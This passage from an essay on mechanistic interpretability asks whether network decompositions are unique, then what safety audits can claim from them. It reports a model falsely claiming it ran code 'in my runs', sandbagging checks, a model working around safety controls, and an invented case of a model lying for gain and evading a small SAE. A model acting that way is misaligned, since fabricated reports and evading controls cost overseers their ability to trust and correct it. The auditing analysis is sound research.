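4. If a researcher's explanation predicts the network's activations at every layer, including under interventions, it is probably close to the implicit one, since its success would otherwise be a miracle too.

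They call the implicit explanation an *ur-explanation* and think that each network has only one. An explanation is faithful if it matches the ur-explanation step by step, but one that only gives the same outputs may not be. The appeals to miracles adapt Hilary Putnam's argument for scientific realism, which holds that theories could hardly make so many accurate new predictions unless they were close to the truth.

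How strongly a successful prediction supports an explanation depends on how many false explanations would also have succeeded. Suppose one in every 100 proposed explanations is close to the truth and always passes researchers' tests, while 5% of the others pass by luck. Of 100 explanations, about six will pass, and only one of them will be close to the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to a formal version of the no-miracles argument, by Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann, that accounts for these base rates. To apply it to a network, researchers would still need a rough estimate of how often false explanations pass, which is one reason to run the same tests on random networks.

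A more serious difficulty is that the no-miracles argument gives a reason to think that a successful explanation is approximately true, but not that it is the only one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define faithfulness as how closely the activations an explanation implies match the network's actual activations at each layer. Both divisions of the identity matrix imply the same activations, so both are perfectly faithful. A complete record of the network's arithmetic on an input is also perfectly faithful, and they acknowledge that such a record is always available but seldom illuminating.

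They also accept that the *best* explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the person seeking it. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and add that someone must also choose how to measure precision. Their realism is compatible with this concession if the ur-explanation is a detailed causal account that shorter explanations approximate for different purposes, but such an account need not divide the network into parts in only one way.

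*Causal abstraction* gives realists a stricter definition of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Once someone specifies which activations correspond to which steps of the algorithm, interchange interventions have definite results, so whether the network meets the definition is a matter of fact. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if the correspondence can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task implements nearly every algorithm for it.

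A realist can reply that the network itself limits which correspondences are reasonable. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, so it can easily read a value stored along a single direction. It can't directly read a value that only an eight-layer nonlinear map can extract, and a value that no later layer could use plays no part in the network's computation. On this view, the way the network computes justifies the preference for simple maps. The limit isn't sharp, because several later layers together can decode more than a single layer can, but it excludes maps that do most of the computation themselves.

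*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes identifiability as "the empirical precondition for realist claims", but doesn't reject mechanistic realism. A realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. That seems right for claims to have found *the* algorithm, but a researcher who claims only that a network contains a certain pathway doesn't need to show that the pathway has no alternatives.

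### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed a milder realism about beliefs. He compared them to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting an object open, but which simplify predictions of how the object will move.

He illustrated his criterion with six pictures of 900 dots each. All six show the same row of black bars, but noise has changed a different share of the dots in each. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Alternatively, one can describe the bars in a few bits and then specify which dots are wrong.

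| Share of dots changed | Bits needed to specify the wrong dots |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 73 |
| 10% | about 422 |
| 25% | about 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

On Dennett's view, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than a full list of the data, even if no one has thought of that description. The bars are a real pattern in the first three pictures in the table but not in the last, where mentioning them does not shorten the description.

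This criterion allows rival patterns in the same data. Suppose one description of a picture takes 20 bits and gets 10% of the dots wrong, and a more detailed one takes 184 bits and gets 5% wrong. Each needs about 442 bits once the bits for correcting its errors are included, so both patterns are real by this criterion. Dennett accepted that two people could see different patterns in the same data without either being mistaken. Similarly, the single base64 latent in a small SAE and the three narrower ones in a larger SAE could all be real if each dictionary shortens the description of the activations. The criterion therefore helps establish that a pattern is real, but not that it is the only real pattern in the data.

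This standard may also count too many patterns as real. The philosopher James McAllister observes that empirical data exhibit many patterns, so someone has to explain which of them are evidence of something in the world. Even the "papers" latent in an untrained transformer could count as real. The choice of data also matters. Two programs that sort lists by different methods produce the same outputs, so no pattern in the outputs can show which program produced them. A record of their internal states can distinguish them, and researchers can obtain one for any network they can run.

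Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is and proposes a stronger criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has it, a short program should be enough to translate the system's states into the pattern. This would exclude many of the flexible alignment maps, because a map that itself performs the algorithm's computation needs a program at least long enough to do so. The criterion works less well for simple algorithms. Checking whether two objects match takes only a line of code, so a map could perform the whole check and still be short. Researchers would need to compare the length of the translation program with that of the algorithm it is supposed to reveal.

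### Where one mechanism ends and another begins

Some philosophers define natural kinds, such as species or diseases, as clusters of properties that a mechanism holds together. If so, facts about mechanisms could settle disputes about kinds. Carl Craver questioned this in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), arguing that convention is "partly but ineliminably" involved in deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins, and when two mechanisms are of the same type.

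Part of the reason is that a mechanism is a mechanism *for* a particular behaviour. Kaiser explains that biologists identify the parts of an organism by everything those parts characteristically do, but identify the components of a mechanism by their role in a single behaviour. In the model that VPD decomposed, one pair of attention subcomponents is important at nearly every position in the text. Removing the pair would probably disrupt almost everything the model does, including its handling of brackets. A researcher can list the pair as part of the bracket mechanism or treat it as a background condition, like the oxygen in a room where a fire starts. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to know why the model can process text at all or why it treats brackets differently from commas.

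A realist can object that a mechanism can depend on which behaviour is being explained without being a matter of convention. The distance to Rome depends on the starting point, but the distance from Paris to Rome is still a fact. Similarly, once a researcher has named the behaviour, the network should determine which components contribute to it.

But contributions come in degrees. Suppose removing five components, one at a time, raises the loss on some task by 0.5, 0.2, 0.08, 0.03 and 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.05, the mechanism has three components, and with a cut-off of 0.02 it has four. The network determines all five numbers but not the cut-off, which is a suppressed variable of the kind Barker and Velasco describe. The choice of cut-off would matter less if the numbers were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.001, because almost any sensible cut-off would give the same mechanism. VPD's results suggest that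 the boundaries in its language model are mostly gradual, since many subcomponents labelled unimportant still contributed a little.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for "the One True Decomposition". They observe that biological mechanisms are nested. For example, a neuron's firing is a simple activity in an account of a brain circuit, but it has its own mechanism, in which ion channels open and close. They add that no level is more mechanistic than the others, and that the most important level depends on whether researchers want to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure.

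The premises don't quite support this conclusion. A realist can say that neurons and ion channels are both real and that accounts at both levels are correct, since the accounts don't conflict. Nested levels show that a system can have several correct decompositions, but facts about the system could still make each of them correct. Pluralists have a better argument when different explanations at the same level are equally good, as with the nearly separate circuits for one task in GPT-2.

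The right level can also be partly an empirical matter. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. They cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded every neuron that was individually selective for information about a task, and could still read that information from the activity of many other neurons. An account based only on selective neurons would therefore have missed something about that brain region, however convenient it was. Williams and colleagues could agree, because such an account would support prediction and intervention less well. But it would do so because of how the region is organised, so their standard depends on facts about real causal structure. Their position is therefore closer to a modest realism than their slogan suggests.

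### Objectivity relative to a task

*Dead Salmons* takes a position between realism and conventionalism. It holds that no single explanation of a network is correct, because people have different purposes, but that finding the best one becomes "an objective inference problem" once a researcher has fixed the task.

Suppose explanation P has an error rate of 2% on questions about a network's ordinary outputs and 30% on questions about interventions. Explanation Q has error rates of 6% and 10%. If more than five-sixths of the questions concern ordinary outputs, P has the lower average error; if fewer do, Q does. Two researchers with different interests can therefore prefer different explanations while agreeing on all four error rates and on which explanation suits which task.

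One can object that this kind of objectivity is too easy to get, since a researcher could choose the task so that a favourite explanation wins. *Dead Salmons* admits that its framework doesn't prevent this, but requires researchers to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption instead of a finding. A stated purpose also limits the choice. Someone who wants to edit a model's behaviour, for example, has no good reason to give five-sixths of the weight to questions about what the model does unedited.

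In general, only an explanation about as detailed as the network itself could answer every possible question about it without error. Any much shorter explanation will get some answers wrong. So even if a realist tries to avoid choosing a task by including every question, someone still has to decide which of those errors matter, because the network determines only how large they are.

The framework also allows for every admissible explanation to be bad. *Dead Salmons* calls the average error of the best one the *residual risk*. If researchers allow only explanations built from linear features and the residual risk is high, linear features are inadequate for the task, even if one set of them is clearly better than the rest.

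### Whether the best explanation is likely to be true

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, most unified or most precise one. Philosophers call these qualities *explanatory virtues* and the reasoning *inference to the best explanation*. Bas van Fraassen objected that the best explanation available may be the best of a bad lot. *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* (Dellsén, 2017) summarises the problem as the possibility that we have no reason to think any of the available explanations is true.

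Systematists have an unusually good answer to the worry that the true explanation may not be among those considered. If four species arose by successive splits from a common ancestor, one of the three possible unrooted trees is correct, and a program can list all three. Their harder problem is deciding which similarities to count as evidence, because someone has to fill in the table of characters before any tree can explain it. The answer also depends on the species having evolved by branching. If they exchanged many of their genes, none of the three trees, including the most parsimonious, is the history of the whole genome.

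Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, argues that van Fraassen's objection defeats only careless versions of inference to the best explanation. On Davey's version, people may infer the best explanation only if they have certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens late in an inquiry. Researchers who listed every circuit in a tiny XOR network were well placed to meet this condition, although they found that no single explanation was best. The condition is usually harder to meet for language models. An SAE considers only explanations in which activations are sums of directions. If a model stores some information in another form, SAEs of every size belong to a bad lot of explanations for that information.

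High residual risk would be a sign of this, but low residual risk doesn't rule it out. Even a lookup table can have zero residual risk if all the questions are about the training data.

Explanatory virtues such as simplicity can't make up for missing evidence. *Dead Salmons* treats them as restrictions on the admissible explanations or as prior probabilities. If a researcher considers the shorter of two explanations four times as likely as the longer one, and both predict every experimental result equally well, the odds are still four to one after the experiments. The shorter explanation is favored only because of the researcher's initial preference, and, as Sober argued about parsimony, that preference must itself be justified by the process that produced the data.

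Some virtues of an explanation are better evidence for it than others. An explanation that correctly predicts the result of an intervention not used to build it has passed a test it could have failed. Brevity often serves instead to make an explanation easier to understand. *Dead Salmons* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. This limit is a good reason to want short explanations, but it doesn't suggest that networks have few components.

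### What a pluralist can call wrong

Pluralists can reject some decompositions, just as a biologist who regards taxonomic ranks as conventions can deny that the flying tetrapods form a clade. A decomposition can imply false predictions, as the circuit containing only pathway B does when someone sets A to 1. Its labels can be wrong, as when a latent labelled "starts with S" stays off for "short". Its author can claim too much, for example by calling one circuit *the* mechanism when another works equally well.

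Pluralism about decompositions has limits. If two decompositions imply different results for the same intervention on the same input, at least one is wrong, whatever purpose each serves. If they agree about every intervention and differ only in how they group the network's pieces, neither shows the other to be wrong, and the disagreement is more like one about whether to rank cats as a family or an order. Researchers can't always tell which kind of disagreement they have, because they may not have tried an intervention for which the decompositions imply different results.

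Pluralists have a harder time criticising a decomposition for what it leaves out, because its author can always answer that the omitted behaviour was never part of the purpose, and can narrow the purpose further with each new failure. Fixing the task before the experiment prevents this. Dropping the questions a decomposition got wrong may also remove the grounds for rejecting its rivals.

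## What a safety audit can claim from a decomposition

An omission can be the worst error in a safety audit. Even a decomposition that fits well doesn't help a developer find out whether a model deceives its users if it covers everything except the deception. People deciding whether to release a model also want to know what isn't in it, so auditors are under pressure to claim that something is absent, which other interpretability researchers can avoid doing.

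An auditor can start by decomposing the network or by looking for something they suspect is there. Sharkey and colleagues call it *reverse engineering* to split a network into parts and then work out what each part does. For example, an auditor might train an SAE and read descriptions of the latents that fire in worrying conversations. In *concept-based* interpretability, the auditor chooses a concept, such as deception, and looks for whatever in the network corresponds to it, often with a probe.

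In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested auditing by training a model to have a hidden objective and having teams search for it. As with a network that has a planted circuit, the organisers knew the answer, so they could check what each team concluded. But they could check conclusions only about the objective they had planted. A team that names it correctly has shown that its tools can find one objective of that kind, but not that the model has no others.

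### How developers word their findings

A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it tried SAE features and two other interpretability methods "as practical tools for investigating model behavior". This description does not imply that the features are the model's own parts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, takes its internal evidence from a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes the activation at a token in ordinary language. An NLA has no dictionary of latents, so nobody has to choose a dictionary size, but researchers still have to ask whether a description matches anything the model uses.

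A Claude-based investigator read transcripts using the NLA and looked for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what it wrote. In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs". The model had no tool for running code. The NLA's descriptions at the words "in my runs" included "never actually ran it in the session" and "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

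Anthropic introduces this example carefully, as something the descriptions "indicated", but its list of findings says the model "internally knows it was fabricated". An activation can carry the information that no code was run even if the model doesn't use that information when it writes the false report. To support the stronger wording, researchers could alter the information and see whether the report changes.

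Anthropic judged that none of the patterns it found indicated a significant misalignment concern. Most of the transcripts came from an early snapshot of the model, and behavioural monitoring had already flagged them as concerning. The findings therefore can't show how common these patterns are in the released model, or what unflagged transcripts contain.

The claims in other cards differ in strength. Anthropic writes that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", which is a claim about what information they contain. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section titled "Internal representations mediating destructive actions". This title is a causal claim, because a representation mediates an action only if changing it would affect the action.

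Wording of this kind often overstates the evidence. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with what each method could establish. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues treat it as a sign of unsettled terminology, not of unreliable findings. But an executive or regulator reading an audit may take these verbs at face value.

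Anthropic expresses claims of absence as degrees of likelihood. One heading in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with four claims, each worded more weakly as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment.

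Weak lines of evidence can add up to strong evidence if they fail independently. Suppose each of four lines of evidence would miss severe misalignment half the time. If their failures are independent, all four miss it one time in 16. But if they fail for the same reason, such as the model behaving well whenever it detects a test, all four could miss it half the time.

By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low". It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so its confidence fell because of the model's behaviour, not because of a discovery about the model's parts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1, kept the rating at low.

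### Five claims and what they need

Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions with Judea Pearl's *causal ladder*. The lowest rung covers whether two things occur together, the middle rung whether changing one changes the other, and the top rung whether a particular outcome would have been different if something else had happened. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Auditors also need to know whether their claims depend on the decomposition, which the ladder alone doesn't show.

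| Claim | Evidence needed | If another decomposition fits equally well |
|---|---|---|
| A part is present | It tracks a property on new inputs, better than random controls do | The direction is still there, but its label may change |
| Changing it changes behaviour | An intervention, compared with similar random ones | The claim survives for the inputs tested |
| It is the mechanism of the behaviour | Evidence that the unaltered model relies on it | Often only "it is *a* mechanism" survives |
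| No other mechanism exists | A search through all the admissible alternatives | One more working circuit refutes the claim |
| The model lacks a harmful mechanism | A search that covers all relevant parts and inputs | One newly found part can refute the claim |

An audit's most reliable claims are about interventions, because once an auditor has written down a direction and how much of it they added, anyone can repeat the experiment without the dictionary that suggested the direction. But the result is about the direction, not the concept in its label. Joshi and colleagues point out that a direction that reliably makes a model refuse requests may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

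To call a part *the* mechanism, an auditor must also show that the model relies on it. A common test is to patch the part from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that doesn't, and then do the reverse. If only the first patch has an effect, the part can produce the behaviour, but the behaviour may not depend on it.

Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the top rung of the causal ladder because it concerns what would have happened on a particular prompt. Researchers can test this in a neural network by rerunning the same prompt with the part removed, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. But it is hard to decide what to hold fixed, since later components may compensate for the missing part.

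When a behaviour has been observed, auditors can at least partly test whether another mechanism can also produce it by removing the known circuit and checking whether the behaviour continues. If it stops on every test input, no remaining pathway was enough to produce it on those inputs. A claim that the model lacks a harmful mechanism is harder to test, because there may be no observed behaviour and no known circuit to remove.

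### Why a good fit doesn't establish absence

A decomposition can fit extremely well and still leave out the part an auditor is looking for. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and, on those tokens, accounts for 10% of the activation's squared length. An SAE that leaves out the feature loses only about 0.0001% of the total squared length. No one would notice this in the reconstruction error, and adding a latent for the feature would barely reduce the training loss.

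The inputs also have to be complete. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and no test prompt does, every decomposition fitted to those prompts may miss the mechanism. The method also has to be able to represent the mechanism's form. SAEs, for example, miss information that isn't stored along directions.

Auditors can still make a limited claim of absence if they know how often their search succeeds. Suppose they initially think there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that their audit would find one 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to

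0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95) ≈ 2%

If the audit would succeed 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Exercises with planted objectives can be used to estimate that success rate, but the estimate applies to real hidden objectives only if they are about as easy to find as planted ones. An objective that arises by accident in training might be spread more thinly through the network or be of a kind nobody thought to plant.

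Behavioural tests have the same gap. Anthropic looked for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in 300 randomly chosen transcripts of Mythos 5.1 taking cybersecurity tests. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10. If the grader would always recognise sandbagging, finding none in 300 transcripts is good evidence that it happens in fewer than 1% of similar ones. But we can't tell from the sample size how often the grader would fail to recognise it.

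### A deception latent in a larger dictionary

In an invented example, auditors test a model in 2,000 conversations in which it could gain by lying. It answers falsely in 200 of them, although it answers the same questions correctly when it has nothing to gain. The auditors train an SAE with 16,384 latents on a middle layer. No latent whose description mentions deception fires in any of the conversations, so the auditors report that the model has "no active deception feature" and that the false answers were probably mistakes.

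A colleague then trains an SAE with 65,536 latents on the same layer. One latent, described as "concealing the truth from the user", fires in 150 of the 200 conversations with false answers and in 20 of the other 1,800.

The match might be luck. If one latent in 10,000 would match the false answers this well by chance, we should expect six or seven such latents in the large dictionary and one or two in the small one. The auditors therefore need to test the latent on new conversations, including some with honest mistakes and some in which a user asks the model to play a liar.

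Suppose the latent passes. The auditors look for its direction in the small dictionary and find that it is roughly 0.6 times the "fiction" direction plus 0.6 times the "contradicts an earlier statement" direction, plus a remainder. If those two directions are perpendicular, they account for 72% of its squared length (0.36 + 0.36), so the small dictionary already contained most of the information, under two labels that hadn't alarmed anyone.

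Finally, the auditors remove the direction from the model's activations. The rate of false answers falls from 10% to 4%, while removing random directions of the same size leaves it near 10%.

The auditors can still say that no latent *labelled* as deception in the small dictionary fired in the original conversations, because that claim is only about the dictionary and its labels. They have to withdraw the claim that the model has no deception feature and the inference that the false answers were mistakes. They can now add that this layer contains a direction that tracks false answers in such conversations, and that removing it more than halves the number of false answers.

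The auditors can't say that they have found the model's deception mechanism, because false answers still occur 4% of the time and nobody has searched for other pathways. They also can't yet say that the model *intends* to deceive, because the direction might represent the user's likely reaction or the falsity of the answer instead of a goal.

Even if the new latent had failed its tests, the original report would still have been too strong. The two SAEs used the same layer and similar training text, and both assume that activations are sums of directions, so they could easily overlook the same thing. A second search that finds nothing therefore adds some support to a claim of absence, but much less than an independent search would.

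### Rules for reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a set of reporting rules that would have prevented most of the trouble in the invented audit. Researchers should

1. state the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, and their queries, admissible explanations and error measure
2. report the residual risk of the chosen explanation
3. work out whether the evidence singles out one explanation and, if it doesn't, report the whole set that fits
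4. show how much the result varies with the random seed, dataset, checkpoint and choice of intervention
5. compare the result with suitable random controls
6. say whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

If the auditors had followed the fourth rule and varied the dictionary size before writing their report, they would have found the troublesome latent themselves. Under the sixth rule, they would also have had to say that "no active deception feature" described only the result of their search, not the model itself.

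Following the rules needn't take much computation. Researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty, and several of the random controls take no more than one pass through the network. Twenty random controls are enough for a *p*-value below 0.05. *Dead Salmons* also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. Auditors looking for leads can use that exemption, provided they don't report a lead as a finding.

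Another rule, suggested by consensus trees in systematics, is to assert only what all the admissible decompositions share. This would be dangerous if applied literally to the invented case. One dictionary has a deception latent and the other doesn't, so the auditors could assert neither that the model has a deception feature nor that it lacks one. The report would omit a well-tested warning because a cruder dictionary lacked the latent.

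The rule works better for the results of interventions than for lists of latents. Both dictionaries can describe the removal of the direction, at least approximately, so the auditors can check what each predicts. If the small dictionary implies that the removal will have no effect, its prediction is false and it is no longer admissible for this question. If it predicts the drop in false answers, the two dictionaries agree on the effect that matters here, even though they divide the layer into different latents.

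A safety audit should need stronger evidence to rule out a harmful pathway than to report one. A single confirmed intervention is enough to show that a harmful pathway exists, but a claim that none exists has to hold under every admissible decomposition. The auditors should decide which decompositions are admissible before they see the results, so that they can't exclude one because it revealed a harmful pathway.

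Auditors should also decide in advance what would change their verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic's decisions about risk categories are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes", and asks what score on its biology tests would have triggered the next threshold. Auditors should ask the same question about findings on a model's internals. If no result from an SAE or an NLA could have delayed a release, a reassuring result is little reason to go ahead.

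### Detection without the right parts

A pragmatist might say that all this is too much to require of an auditor. Joshi and colleagues describe the pragmatic view of Neel Nanda and colleagues, which is that researchers should choose measurable tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by how well the methods perform on them. On this view, an auditor who wants to catch lies needs a good lie detector, and it doesn't matter whether the detector uses the network's true parts.

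By this standard, SAEs have done rather badly. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained directly on activations, using more than 100 datasets and including difficult conditions such as few examples, mislabelled examples or test data unlike the training data. The SAE-based classifiers won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that, for detecting harmful intent in users' requests, simple linear probes generalised better to unfamiliar kinds of request than sparse SAE-based probes. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

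A probe has an advantage because it can use everything in the activation, while a classifier trained on latents can use only what the SAE kept. Even a high score on such a task would not validate an SAE's directions, since Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with frozen decoders matched trained ones at recognising concepts.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds elsewhere. They see the failures of SAE-based probes on new kinds of data as a failure of identification, because the training data didn't determine which features would generalise. This warning is fair, but it applies to every probe. A linear probe trained on crude lies may miss subtle ones, regardless of what we believe about the network's parts.

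They also concede a good deal to the pragmatists by listing the weakest form of identification that each task may require. To classify inputs, it is enough to know the representation up to a linear mixing of its coordinates. To steer a model, one may need only the right subspace, but to edit a particular piece of knowledge, one needs the individual elements. If that is right, a detector can work well under a decomposition that gets every individual feature wrong, and auditors who only want detection don't need to know which dictionary is correct.

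Auditors have to account for a detector's error rates. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. Suppose the rate is exactly 0.01%, and a detector catches 99% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million completions, it will catch 99 of the 100 workarounds and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so roughly 1% of its alarms will be correct. *Dead Salmons* adds that a benchmark of usefulness needs random controls and uncertainty estimates, like any other test.

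A probe also needs someone to say what it should detect and to supply examples, which nobody can do at the start of an audit for an unknown objective. Auditors can use an SAE or an NLA to find a possibility they hadn't considered, then test it with a probe and an intervention. The decomposition needn't be unique or complete for this purpose, and trying several dictionary sizes helps because each may lead to a different possibility. If the auditors find nothing this way, they still haven't shown that the model is safe.
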